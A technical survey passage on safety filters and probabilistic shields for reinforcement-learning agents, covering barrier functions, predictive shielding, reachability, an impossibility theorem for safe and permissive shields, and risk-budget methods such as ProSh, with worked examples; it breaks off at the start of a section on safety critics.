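The filter also needs accurate dynamics and a current state. At 10 m/s, a distance reading that is 0.1 s old is wrong by 1 m, half of this car's margin. *Physical AI* (2026) lists fresh state estimates with justified error bounds among the requirements for a working filter, along with a fallback for when the optimisation fails. For many continuous-time systems, the filter solves a quadratic program, which computers do quickly and reliably. *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems* (Agrawal and Sreenath,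 2017) shows that the discrete-time version is in general a harder nonlinear program, so optimisation failure is a practical concern there.

If the disturbance has no upper bound, as with Gaussian noise, no barrier can rule out failure. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) requires the barrier condition to hold only on average, and bounds the probability of failure over a finite number of steps.

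### Backup plans that end somewhere safe

A barrier function must be valid at every state in its set. Model predictive shielding avoids this by checking only the state the system is about to enter. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, assumes known dynamics without disturbances, a backup policy, and a terminal safe set in which the backup policy can keep the system forever, such as the states in which a car is parked. At each step the filter does the following:

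1. It simulates the task policy's proposed input for one step.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup policy for up to $N$ steps.
3. If the simulation reaches the terminal set without a failure, the filter executes the proposed input. Otherwise it executes the backup policy's input.

A state is recoverable if the backup policy passes this simulation from it. Under the theorem, a system that starts in the terminal set never fails. If the current state is recoverable, the next state is too, whichever policy's input the filter executes. If it executes the task policy's input, it has just checked that the next state is recoverable. If it executes the backup policy's input, the next state lies on a path that already leads safely to the terminal set.

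With full braking as the backup policy and a long enough simulation, this filter allows our car the same accelerations as the barrier with $\alpha = 1$, up to 4.77 m/s². In 20 steps of 0.1 s the car can stop only from 10 m/s or less, so a 20-step filter would reject any acceleration, even with a kilometre of open road ahead. This error makes the filter too cautious but not unsafe. Leaving out the terminal set is dangerous, because a simulation without a collision can still end in a state from which a collision is unavoidable.

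The backup policy can be a neural network, because the filter simulates the policy before relying on it. With a poor backup policy, the filter intervenes more often but remains safe. Bastani trained policies to move a cart while balancing a pole in runs of 200 steps, then tested them in runs of 1,000. Without the filter, the policy almost always let the pole fall too far, but with it the pole stayed within the limit throughout. When the filter had only a controller that balanced the pole in place, and no policy for recovering from faster motion, it was just as safe but the cart hardly moved.

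A predictive safety filter searches for a plan instead of simulating a fixed policy. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, have the filter solve

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - u_{\text{task}}\| \quad \text{such that all planned states and inputs are allowed and } x_N \in \Omega_T,$$

where $\Omega_T$ is the terminal safe set, and then execute $u_0$. If the task policy's input can begin a safe plan, the filter leaves it unchanged.

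Suppose the filter has found a plan $u_0, u_1, \dots, u_{N-1}$ and executed $u_0$. With an exact model, the system is now in the planned state $x_1$, and the remaining inputs $u_1, \dots, u_{N-1}$ still lead safely to $\Omega_T$, so they form a valid plan that is one step shorter. The filter searches for a new plan of full length and uses a shorter one if it finds none. If the full-length search fails $N$ times in a row, the system has reached $\Omega_T$, where a controller with its own safety proof takes over.

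When the model is inexact, the system will not land exactly on $x_1$, and the old plan may now lead into an obstacle. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the limits progressively along the plan, leaving room for later corrections. They prove that for any amount of tightening, the filter can tolerate some small enough model error. If the error stays below that level with probability at least $p$ over the whole run and a first plan exists, the system stays safe with at least that probability. The proof also assumes that feedback can shrink small deviations from the plan. In their pendulum simulation, the limits at the end of the 20-step plan were about 38% tighter than the real ones. With the filter, the policy learned to swing the pendulum upright in eight episodes without letting it go more than 5 degrees past vertical, whereas the same learning policy without the filter broke the limits.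 But they chose the tightening by repeated simulation, so the experiment does not establish the error level that the theorem requires.

If the error is larger than the tightening allows, the filter may find no plan of any length. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that minor deviations from the model can cause this. They add a second optimisation problem that always has a solution because it penalises violations instead of forbidding them. They prove that solving it steers the system back towards states with a valid plan, though the system may break its limits on the way.

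### A game against the disturbance

Reachability filters compute the maximal safe set itself, with the disturbance as an opponent. This resembles the game behind the classical shield, except that the players compete over a number. Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, showed that the question of whether a pursuer catches an evader can become a contest over the closest distance between them. For a filter, that number is the smallest margin $g$ that the system will ever have. Hsu and colleagues give the recursion, which starts from $V_H(x) = g(x)$ and works backwards in time:

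$$V_k(x) = \min\Big\{ g(x),\; \max_u \min_d V_{k+1}(f(x,u,d)) \Big\}.$$

As the horizon grows, $V_k$ converges to a function $V$, and the maximal safe set is $\{x : V(x) \ge 0\}$. The filter accepts an input if $V$ stays nonnegative at the next state under every disturbance, and otherwise executes the input that maximises the worst-case $V$. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) notes that the result is conservative because the disturbance in the recursion responds to the input, whereas real wind does not.

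$V$ also satisfies the barrier condition. The recursion implies $V(x) \le \max_u \min_d V(f(x,u,d))$, so some input keeps $V$ from decreasing under any disturbance. Inside the safe set, that input meets the condition for every $\alpha$. A designer who has computed $V$ can therefore use it as $h$ with a small $\alpha$. This avoids the jerky motion that Hsu and colleagues describe when a filter switches abruptly at the boundary.

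The disturbance bound has a large effect on what the filter allows. Suppose that an unknown slope or tailwind can add up to 0.5 m/s² to the car's acceleration. In the worst case the car brakes at 4.5 m/s² and needs 11.1 m to stop, so $V$ is 0.9 m. The filter now requires the car to brake at 0.99 m/s² or more, whereas without the disturbance it allowed an acceleration of 4.77 m/s². With a bound of 1 m/s², the stopping distance is 12.5 m, $V$ is −0.5 m, and the car starts outside the safe set. Ganai and colleagues list this kind of excessive caution among the method's main drawbacks.

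A disturbance bound that is too small removes the guarantee. If the designer assumes 0.5 m/s² and the slope adds 1 m/s², the filter will treat the car at 12 m as safe, but the car will hit the wall even if it brakes fully from there. The recursion also needs the dynamics $f$ and enough computing power for the grid. The grid's numerical error can misplace the boundary of the safe set. Neural networks can approximate $V$ for larger systems, but without the guarantee. Hsu and colleagues suggest instead training the network as a backup policy and having the filter simulate every state the disturbance could produce under that policy, so that the safety proof depends on the simulation and the disturbance bound.

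## Can a filter cap the probability of failure without blocking safe policies?

If every action carries some risk, the designer has to accept a threshold $\nu$ above zero for the probability of ever failing. A policy then counts as safe if its failure probability from the initial state is at most $\nu$. Ideally, a filter would make every policy safe and leave every already safe policy unchanged, as the classical shield does when $\nu = 0$.

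### Small permitted risks add up

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, describe a filter called the δ-shield, which compares each action with the safest one available. It rates an action by the smallest failure probability that any policy can still achieve after taking it,

$$Q_{\min}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{\min}(s'),$$

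and allows the action if

$$\delta \cdot Q_{\min}(s,a) \;\le\; \min_{a'} Q_{\min}(s,a').$$

Here $\delta$ is a ratio between risks, not a limit on the failure probability. With $\delta = 0.5$, the shield allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. With $\delta = 1$ it allows only the safest actions, and with $\delta = 0$ it allows every action. The safest action is always allowed, so the shield leaves the minimal risk of every state unchanged, as Jansen and colleagues prove.

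That theorem describes the best policy the shield allows, but the agent may follow a much worse one. Suppose a drone must cross a windy square at the end of its route, with a 10% chance of crashing there. It first reaches two shortcuts, each with its own 10% chance of a crash, and it can avoid either one by a detour that adds no risk. At each shortcut, $Q_{\min}$ is 0.1 for the detour and $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$ for the shortcut. Since $0.5 \times 0.19$ is less than 0.1, a δ-shield with $\delta = 0.5$ allows both shortcuts, and a drone that takes both crashes with probability $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$. With twenty such shortcuts the probability would be 0.89, and every one would still pass the check, because $Q_{\min}$ is calculated as if the drone will act as safely as possible afterwards, even if it goes on to take every remaining shortcut.

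Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can lead to failure with high probability. They mention a stricter alternative that rates each action as if the agent will then act as dangerously as possible. This rating holds whatever the agent does next, but a filter that uses it may block every action in some states.

A fixed limit on each action's risk has the same problem as the ratio. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps and a limit of 0.1 for the whole run. Each step offers a safe action and one that fails with probability 0.1. Their preferred shield allows any action after which the minimal risk is within the limit, so it allows the risky action all four times, which gives a failure probability of 0.34. A filter that tracks earlier risks could allow the risky action just once. Könighofer and colleagues object that such filters tend to be conservative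 and hard to compute, and that they restrict an agent because of risks it has already survived. But a cap on the failure probability of the whole run has to count those risks, even though they don't affect what happens next.

Heck and colleagues prove that the δ-shield can allow unsafe policies and block safe ones. If the threshold and the minimal risk are both 0.2, a δ-shield with $\delta = 0.5$ still allows an action with a risk of 0.4, so a single action can break the threshold. With the same threshold, if one action has no risk and the other has a risk of exactly 0.2, every policy is safe, yet the shield blocks the second action for any positive $\delta$. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) make unsafe actions less likely instead of blocking them. They prove that the policy's choice in each state becomes at least as safe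 as before, but this does not cap the failure probability of a run either.

Even when it doesn't cap the probability of failure, a δ-shield can prevent many failures. Jansen and colleagues tested one with a ten-step horizon on Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player through a maze. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during 300 training episodes from 4% to 84%. In a large maze with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to avoid being surrounded.

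### The impossibility theorem

Heck and colleagues define a shield as any function that takes the history of the run and the policy's proposed choice, and returns the choice to execute. A choice is a probability distribution over actions, so the definition covers randomized policies. The history includes all past states, actions and choices. They call a shield safe if it makes every policy safe, and permissive if it leaves every safe policy unchanged. They prove that for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with five states and no loops in which no shield is both safe and permissive.

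In the MDP for $\nu = 0.5$, the system moves from the start to state $s_1$ or $s_2$ with probability 0.5 each. In both states, the agent chooses between a safe action, which ends the run harmlessly, and a fatal action, which always leads to failure.

| Choice in $s_1$ | Choice in $s_2$ | Failure probability | Safe at $\nu = 0.5$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0 | Yes |
| Fatal | Safe | 0.5 | Yes |
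| Safe | Fatal | 0.5 | Yes |
| Fatal | Fatal | 1 | No |

Suppose some shield is both safe and permissive, and consider the policy that chooses the fatal action in both states. When the run reaches $s_1$, the shield either changes the fatal action or allows it.

1. If the shield changes it, consider the policy that is fatal only in $s_1$. On reaching $s_1$, this policy has the same history and makes the same proposal, so the shield changes its choice too. But this policy is safe, so the shield is not permissive.
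2. If the shield lets it through, it must change the fatal proposal in $s_2$, since otherwise the run fails with probability 1. Now consider the policy that is fatal only in $s_2$. It has the same history and makes the same proposal there, so the shield changes its choice too. This policy is also safe, so again the shield is not permissive.

The same argument works for other thresholds if we change the probabilities at the start. For $\nu = 0.1$, suppose the run fails immediately with probability 0.05, reaches $s_1$ and $s_2$ with probability 0.05 each, and otherwise ends harmlessly. One fatal choice then gives a failure probability of 0.10, and two give 0.15.

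The proof holds even if the shield has unlimited computing power and memory and full access to the model, because the shield still cannot observe what the policy would have chosen in the branch that did not occur. If it could query the policy about both branches in advance, it could compute the failure probability before the run and intervene only when the policy was unsafe. For a large neural network policy, this would require evaluating the network on every history that might arise. Alternatively, the agent could divide its permitted risk between the branches itself.

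### Guessing the best or the worst about the other branches

Heck and colleagues construct two shields that each keep one of the strong guarantees and weaken the other.

- **Weak safety:** at every point in a run, some safe policy would have made exactly the choices executed so far.
- **Weak permissiveness:** the shield changes a choice only if some unsafe policy would have made exactly the choices proposed so far, including this one.

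The optimistic shield is permissive and weakly safe. It keeps a running total called the incurred risk, which measures how much more dangerous the choices on this path were than the safest ones:

$$\text{risk} = \sum_{k=0}^{t} p_k \big(Q_{\min}(s_k, d_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\big).$$

Here $d_k$ is the choice in state $s_k$, $Q_{\min}(s_k,d_k)$ is the average rating of the actions weighted by their probabilities under $d_k$, and $p_k$ is the probability of reaching this point on the path under the earlier choices. The shield allows a choice if the total, including that choice, is at most $\nu - V_{\min}(s_0)$. Otherwise it restricts the policy to the safest actions.

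The pessimistic shield is safe and weakly permissive. Its running total is the incurred safety, which measures how much safer the choices were than the most dangerous ones:

$$\text{safety} = \sum_{k=0}^{t} p_k \big(V_{\max}(s_k) - Q_{\max}(s_k, d_k)\big).$$

$V_{\max}$ and $Q_{\max}$ are the failure probabilities if the agent acts as dangerously as possible from then on. This shield allows a choice only if the total is at least $V_{\max}(s_0) - \nu$.

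Heck and colleagues' numerical example has the same probabilities as the drone with two shortcuts. Its minimal risk at the start is 0.1 and its maximal risk is 0.271. Let the threshold be 0.2, and suppose the drone tosses a fair coin to decide whether to take the first shortcut.

| | Optimistic shield | Pessimistic shield |
|---|---|---|
| Running total | $0.5 \times 0.19 + 0.5 \times 0.1 - 0.1 = 0.045$ | $0.271 - (0.5 \times 0.271 + 0.5 \times 0.19) = 0.0405$ |
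| Condition | At most $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$ | At least $0.271 - 0.2 = 0.071$ |
| Result | Allows the coin toss | Requires the detour |

After the coin toss, the drone's overall failure probability will be 0.145 if it acts as safely as possible and 0.2305 if it acts as dangerously as possible. The optimistic shield in effect compares 0.145 with the threshold, and the pessimistic shield compares 0.2305 with it.

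Now suppose the drone also takes the second shortcut every time. Its incurred risk rises to 0.0855 if it got there by the first shortcut, and to 0.09 if it got there by the detour. Both are below 0.1, so the optimistic shield never intervenes, even though the drone crashes with probability 0.2305. In the two-branch MDP, this shield allows the fatal action in both states, and the run fails with probability 1.

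With the pessimistic shield, the drone must take the first detour, which raises its incurred safety to 0.081. Because this is above 0.071, the drone may then take the second shortcut, giving a failure probability of 0.19. In the two-branch MDP, however, this shield never allows a fatal action, because it reserves all the permitted risk for the branch that did not occur.

The proofs of the two strong guarantees use the fact that the incurred risk on one path is only part of the total over all paths. A policy's extra risks, summed over all possible paths, are at most its failure probability minus $V_{\min}(s_0)$. No term in the sum is negative, so the incurred risk on any single path is also at most this difference. For a safe policy, the difference is at most $\nu - V_{\min}(s_0)$, so the optimistic shield never changes it.

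By the same reasoning, the incurred safety on a path is at most $V_{\max}(s_0)$ minus the filtered policy's failure probability. If the incurred safety ever reaches $V_{\max}(s_0) - \nu$, that probability is at most $\nu$. If it never does, the pessimistic shield has allowed only the safest actions, so the failure probability equals the minimal risk.

### Saturated shields

In the two-branch MDP, a shield could allow the fatal action in $s_1$ and block it in $s_2$. Every policy would then fail with probability at most 0.5, and the shield would allow more policies than the pessimistic one. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe, and there are usually many such shields. For any $p$ between 0 and 1, one saturated shield lets the policy choose the fatal action with probability up to $p$ in $s_1$ and up to $1-p$ in $s_2$.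 The most dangerous policy it allows fails with probability $0.5p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5$. None of these shields is more permissive than all the others, so someone has to choose how to divide the risk between the two branches.

Heck and colleagues prove that every finite MDP has a saturated shield, meaning a safe shield that cannot be extended without becoming unsafe, for every threshold that at least one policy can meet. They take any chain of safe shields in which each allows at least as much as the one before, and form a combined shield that allows whatever any of them allows. If the combined shield allowed an unsafe policy, that policy would already exceed the threshold within some finite number of steps $N$. Only finitely many histories have at most $N$ steps, so a single shield in the chain would allow all the policy's choices in those histories. That shield would then be unsafe, which contradicts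 the assumption, so the combined shield is safe. Zorn's lemma, which depends on the axiom of choice, then implies that some safe shield cannot be extended. The proof does not show how to find one.

Their practical method builds a shield from a log of past runs. It starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and goes through the logged choices in order:

1. Add the next logged choice, with the history that led to it, to what the shield allows.
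2. Compute the highest failure probability of any policy that the enlarged shield would allow.
3. Keep the addition if this probability is at most $\nu$, and otherwise discard it.

The shield is safe after every round and agrees with some saturated shield on all the logged choices. The shield depends on the order of the log. If a fatal choice in $s_1$ comes first, it uses up the permitted risk, and the method rejects the fatal choice in $s_2$ even if that choice would have earned far more reward.

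All these calculations need correct transition probabilities, whereas the classical shield requires only the set of possible transitions. If the true probability of moving to $s_1$ is 0.6, a shield that allows the fatal action there permits a failure probability of 0.6.

### Why the shield must not change during a run

The same method works online. The shield stays fixed during each episode, and afterwards the algorithm tries to add the policy's proposed choices to those the shield allows. A new risky choice is therefore blocked the first time but may be allowed from the next episode on.

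Heck and colleagues prove that the guarantee can break if the algorithm allows a new choice immediately instead of making the agent wait, even if it first checks that the enlarged shield is safe. The two-branch MDP again shows why. Suppose the shield starts by allowing only safe actions, and the policy proposes the fatal action in both states. If the run reaches $s_1$, the algorithm finds that allowing the fatal action there gives a safe shield, so it allows the action and the run fails. The same happens if the run reaches $s_2$ instead. Either enlarged shield would have been safe if the algorithm had chosen it before the run. But the algorithm chooses after chance has picked the branch, and it allows the fatal action in that branch, so the run fails with probability 1.

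### How permissive are the safe shields in practice?

Heck and colleagues compared these shields on the same four tasks as the classical shield, with models of between 15 and about 87,000 states. In each task they tested an agent trained only for reward, a cautious agent and a random agent, at three thresholds each. They measured the failure probability and the share of the agent's choices that each shield allowed over the first 50 steps. The δ-shield in the table is a variant that compares risks by their difference, because the version that uses their ratio allows no risk where the safest action has none. The table shows results for the agents trained only for reward, at a threshold of 0.2, and each pair gives the failure probability and the share of choices allowed.

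| Task | Failure with no shield | Share allowed by the classical shield | Additive δ-shield | Shield built from logs | Shield built online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.125 | 2% | 0.125, 74% | 0.125, 97% | 0.125, 94% |
| Power management | 0.479 | 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.097, 91% | 0.062, 87% |
| Small drone grid | 0.240 | 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.200, 66% | 0.160, 54% |
| Large drone grid | 0.912 | 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.200, 74% | 0.197, 73% |

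The shields built from logs or online stayed within the threshold and allowed far more choices than the classical shield in most of these cases. The additive δ-shield did well on the large drone grid but had no effect in the power-management task, where the failure probability stayed at 0.479 even when the threshold was 0.01. At that threshold, the shield built from logs lowered the failure probability to 0.010 and still allowed 79% of the choices.

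The optimistic and pessimistic shields were of little practical use. With the optimistic shield, the agent on the large drone grid failed in 59% of simulated episodes. The pessimistic shield allowed almost exactly the same choices as the classical one in all four tasks.

The online figures also come from simulated 50-step episodes, so they exclude any later failures. The figures for the shield built from logs are instead exact calculations on the model.

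The shields also blocked some choices of agents that were already safe. On the small drone grid, the cautious agent fails with probability 0.014 without a shield, but at a threshold of 0.2 the shield built from logs allowed only 86% of its choices. A shield can be built around a single safe policy and leave it unchanged, so the theorem does not make this blocking unavoidable for any one policy. The more likely cause is a lack of data, because the shield allows a risky choice only after a history that appears in the log, and this log covered one million steps.

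A memoryless shield, which ignores the history and stores one rule per state, needs less data. In the power-management task, it allowed all of the cautious agent's choices at a threshold of 0.2, compared with 98% for the shield that used the full history. On the large drone grid, however, it allowed only 16% of the reward-trained agent's choices, no more than the classical shield, while the full-history shield allowed 74%. The shields added little computation. In the main speed test, even the online shield checked at least 700 choices per second, and no shield added more than 500 megabytes of memory.

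## How does a risk budget give an exact probabilistic guarantee?

A shield that observes only one path through a run needs an assumption about the risks the policy would take on other paths. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) removes the need for this assumption by requiring the agent to declare, before each step, how it divides its permitted risk among the possible outcomes.

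### Two conditions on every step

They extend each state $s$ by a number $q$, the risk budget, which is the failure probability the agent may still incur from that point on. A run starts with $q = \nu$, the threshold for the whole run. At each step the agent chooses a probability $x_a$ for each action, and it also declares a budget $\alpha(s')$ for each possible next state. Its choice must satisfy

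$$\sum_a x_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\alpha(s') \;\le\; q \qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha(s') \ge \beta(s') \text{ for every } s'.$$

The environment then moves to some $s'$, and $\alpha(s')$ becomes the new budget. Before training, the designer computes the function $\beta$, an upper bound on the minimal risk $V_{\min}$. The first condition requires that the declared budgets not exceed the current one on average. The second stops the agent from entering a state with less budget than the safest policy would need there. A failure state has a minimal risk of 1, so its budget is always 1.

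Suppose the drone with two shortcuts and a windy square at the end has a threshold of 0.2 and an exact $\beta$. The first shortcut has a crash probability of 0.1, so if the drone takes it and survives, its remaining budget $b$ must satisfy $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9\,b \le 0.2$. This limits $b$ to about 0.111, just above the 0.1 needed for the windy square. At the second shortcut, flying through requires a budget of 0.19 and the detour requires 0.1, so the drone may take the shortcut with a probability of at most about 12%. If it does so at the maximum rate, its overall failure probability is exactly 0.2. It can instead take the first detour, keep its whole budget of 0.2, and then take the second shortcut every time. The pessimistic shield permits only this second plan.

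The agent must also always have a choice that satisfies both conditions. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall therefore require $\beta$ to be inductive, which means that in every state, some action keeps the average of $\beta$ over the next states at or below $\beta(s)$. The agent can then always take that action and declare each next state's $\beta$ value as its budget.

### Why the threshold holds

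Let $w_n(s,q)$ be the probability that the agent fails within $n$ steps from state $s$ with budget $q$, under any policy that obeys the two conditions. The proof shows by induction that $w_n(s,q) \le q$.

For $n = 0$, the agent has failed only if $s$ is a failure state, and there the budget is 1. Now suppose the claim holds for $n$. After one more step the agent is in some $s'$ with budget $\alpha(s')$, and from there it fails within $n$ steps with probability at most $\alpha(s')$. Therefore

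$$w_{n+1}(s,q) \;\le\; \sum_a x_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\alpha(s') \;\le\; q.$$

As $n$ grows, $w_n$ approaches the probability of ever failing, so this probability is also at most $q$. At the start of the run, $q$ equals $\nu$.

As with the classical shield, the guarantee holds from the first training episode, but here the designer must know the exact transition probabilities that matter for safety. The agent can still learn the reward entirely by trial and error. The 2025 theorem covers policies that depend only on the current state and budget. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, proves the same result for policies that use the whole history, and for models that give only a range for each probability.

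### How much reward the shield can cost

Suppose $\beta$ is exact, and take any safe policy of the original MDP. The agent can copy it by declaring, for each next state, the probability that this policy would fail from there. These probabilities average to the policy's failure probability in the current state, so the first condition holds. None of them is lower than the minimal risk, so the second holds too. Every safe policy therefore has a copy in the extended process, and the best reward stays the same.

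When rewards are discounted but failures are not, the best safe policy may need to depend on the past. The budget summarizes the relevant history, so in the extended process some optimal policy depends only on the current state and budget.

A computed $\beta$ usually lies slightly above $V_{\min}$, which forces the agent to reserve a little more risk than it needs. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the resulting loss of reward vanishes as $\beta$ approaches $V_{\min}$, provided that some policy has a failure probability strictly below the threshold. This proviso is known as Slater's condition. Their 2025 proof gives no rate, but the later work on robust shielding does. Let $e$ be the largest error of $\beta$ in any state, and let all rewards lie between $-Z$ and $Z$. Then

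$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \varepsilon \cdot \frac{2Z}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{e}{e + \nu - \beta(s_0)}.$$

The factor $2Z/(1-\gamma)$ is the difference between the highest and lowest conceivable returns, so the shield can reduce the return by at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of that range. With $\nu = 0.05$, $\beta(s_0) = 0.04$ and $e = 0.0001$, $\varepsilon$ is about 1%. It approaches 100% as $\beta(s_0)$ approaches the threshold.

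A single coin toss explains the formula. To copy a safe policy despite the error in $\beta$, the agent can add $e$ to every budget it declares, but it would then need $\nu + e$ at the start. It can make up the difference by following the safest policy instead with probability $\varepsilon$, which needs only $\beta(s_0)$. The average is

$$(1-\varepsilon)(\nu + e) + \varepsilon\,\beta(s_0) = \nu.$$

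This works in the 2026 construction because its first condition also averages over the agent's own random choice of budgets.

### Why the bound must come from above

The usual way to compute $V_{\min}$ is value iteration. It starts with 1 on the failure set and 0 everywhere else, and repeatedly applies the Bellman equation for minimal risk. After $k$ rounds, each value is the smallest achievable probability of failing within about $k$ steps. The values don't include later failures, so they approach $V_{\min}$ from below.

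The error can be large even when the values barely change from one round to the next. Suppose a patrolling robot has no choice of action, and at each step it fails with probability 0.001, finishes safely with probability 0.001, and otherwise continues. Its true risk is 0.5. Value iteration gives 0.001 after one round and 0.001998 after two. A program that stops once the values change by less than 0.001 would then report a risk of about 0.002. With that number as $\beta$, an agent with a risk budget of 0.002 could send the robot on patrol, and no later choice could keep the risk within the budget.

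Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use interval iteration, which runs a second sequence downwards from 1. For the robot, the two sequences after $k$ rounds are

$$0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.998^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.998^k.$$

The true risk always lies between the lower and upper values. The gap shrinks to 0.01 after about 2,300 rounds. The upper value is then 0.505, and the designer can use it as $\beta$. Because the upper sequence never rises from one round to the next, this $\beta$ is also inductive. Linear programming would give the exact answer, but it is slower in practice.

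The downward sequence can get stuck above the true risk. For example, a parked car can stay parked forever, so its true risk is 0. But if its value starts at 1, staying parked leads back to the same value of 1, and the value may never fall. The elimination procedure behind the classical shield finds all the states with zero minimal risk, and setting their values to 0 before the iteration starts removes the problem.

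### The two-branch case again

In the two-branch MDP behind the impossibility theorem, with a threshold of 0.5, the agent can declare a budget of 1 for $s_1$ and 0 for $s_2$, which lets it choose the fatal action in $s_1$ but not in $s_2$, or it can declare the reverse. It cannot declare 1 for both, because the average would be 1, which exceeds the threshold. It can also split the risk by declaring $b$ for $s_1$ and $1-b$ for $s_2$, and then choose the fatal action with probability up to $b$ in $s_1$ and up to $1-b$ in $s_2$. The saturated shields of Heck and colleagues impose the same limits, but here the agent picks $b$ and can learn which split earns the most reward.

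The two papers together suggest why this does not contradict the impossibility theorem. The theorem's proof relies on policies that a shield cannot tell apart when they reach $s_1$. With risk budgets, the agent declares how it divides its risk between the branches before chance picks one. An agent whose policy is fatal only in $s_1$ can declare a budget of 1 for $s_1$ and 0 for the other branch, but no permitted declaration lets an agent follow a policy that is fatal in both.

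However, the designer can no longer put the shield around an existing policy that outputs only actions, because the policy must also output budgets. Learning may also take longer because the state and action spaces are larger.

A simpler scheme sets a risk limit for each time step in advance. *RECREG* (2026) proves that if these limits add up to at most $\epsilon$, and the backup policy fails with probability at most $\epsilon$ from the start, then the shielded policy also fails with probability at most $\epsilon$. The proof adds up the risks with a union bound. This scheme cannot move risk from one branch to another. In the two-branch MDP, the fatal action has a risk of 1 once the agent is in $s_1$, so limits that add up to 0.5 can never permit it.

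### Tests with a known model

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), with and without the shield, on six tasks with thresholds from 0.001 to 0.05. The tasks ranged in size from a grid world with 81 states to a version of Pac-Man with one ghost, which had over 100,000 states even with the coins left out of the safety model. In a media-streaming task, the agent had to keep a data buffer from running empty over 40 steps, and it failed if it used the fast filling rate more than 20 times.

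The shielded agent stayed within the threshold throughout training in every task. It learned a little more slowly than the unshielded agent in most tasks. It learned much more slowly in two tasks where it had to cross or go around lava, because the direct route was too risky and it had to find another.

The shielded agent also earned more reward than two standard methods for constrained MDPs: constrained policy optimisation and PPO-Lagrangian, which penalises cost with an adjustable weight. Some of this advantage may come from the strict thresholds, which seem to slow those methods down. When the team raised the threshold to 0.5, constrained policy optimisation reached the best policy in the media-streaming task and the smallest grid world, but took much longer than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian did not converge in either environment.

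### ProSh: a learned critic in place of the model

*ProSh* (Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) adapts the method to environments without a known model. Its budget $x$ limits expected discounted cost instead of failure probability. A learned backup critic $Q_b(s,a)$ estimates the smallest cost the agent can achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $Q_b(s)$ is the lowest of these estimates over all actions.

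Without a model, the agent cannot check an average over next states, so it declares a budget $y_a$ for each action instead. Each $y_a$ must be at least $Q_b(s,a)$, and their average under the policy may not exceed $x$. If the average is too high, the shield mixes in the action that the critic rates safest, with just enough probability to bring the average down to $x$. For example, if the agent proposes an average of 0.4, its budget is 0.3 and the safest action needs 0.1, the shield executes the safest action a third of the time. After the move, the new budget is

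$$x' = Q_b(s') + \frac{y_a - Q_b(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

The next state thus receives what the critic says it needs, plus whatever the agent declared beyond the minimum.

With an exact critic, the immediate cost plus $\gamma$ times the expected new budget equals $y_a$, and the induction works as before. With an error of up to $\Delta$, that equation can be off at every step, by $\Delta$ from the estimate for the current action and by $\gamma\Delta$ from the estimate for the next state. The theorem bounds the discounted total:

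$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \;\le\; x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{if } x_0 \ge Q_b(s_0).$$

Even a small critic error can make this bound useless. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\Delta = 0.01$, the errors at the next states alone contribute $\gamma\Delta/(1-\gamma) = 0.99$, and the full slack is 2. If each failure costs 1 and ends the episode, the expected cost can never exceed 1, so the bound holds trivially. Reducing the slack to 0.01 would require a critic accurate to within 0.00005 for every state and action.

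ProSh preserves optimality only in deterministic environments. There, some shielded policy earns at least as much as the best policy within the cost limit $d$, though its own cost may be as high as $d + 4\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. When transitions are random, the budget update can rule out the best safe policy. In the two-branch MDP, ignoring discounting, an exact critic gives both branches a minimal cost of 0, so the update assigns each a budget of 0.5 and the agent can no longer declare 1 and 0. If the fatal action gives a reward of 10 in $s_1$ and 1 in $s_2$, and the safe actions give none, the best safe policy takes the fatal action only in $s_1$ and earns 5 on average. Under ProSh, the agent can take the fatal action only half the time in each branch, and earns 2.75 on average.

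Hamel-de le Court and colleagues compared ProSh with five other algorithms on simulated robots, including a running "half cheetah" with a speed limit. They report that ProSh stayed largely within the cost limit during training. Of the other algorithms, only PPO-Saute was comparably safe. It generally earned less reward than ProSh, although it earned the most with a one-legged hopping robot. The experiments used a cost discount of 0.995 and cost limits of 5 or 10. At that discount, a critic error of 0.01 gives a slack of 4, so the costs in these runs were much lower than the theorem would guarantee with such a critic.

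## What does a safety critic converge to?

The guarantee for ProSh assumes that its learned critic is close to the correct one. Training moves a critic towards a solution of its Bellman equation. Bellman equations for safety often have several solutions when there is no discount factor, so training may end at the wrong one. Adding a discount factor makes the solution unique, but it usually differs from the quantity the designer wanted.

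### Three critics and their equations

The table gives the undiscounted equation for each kind of critic. $V(s)$ is the value of state $s$ when the agent always takes the best available action. As before, $c(s)$ is 1 only in failure states and $g(s)$ is the safety margin.

| Critic | Undiscounted equation | Correct solution |
|---|---|---|
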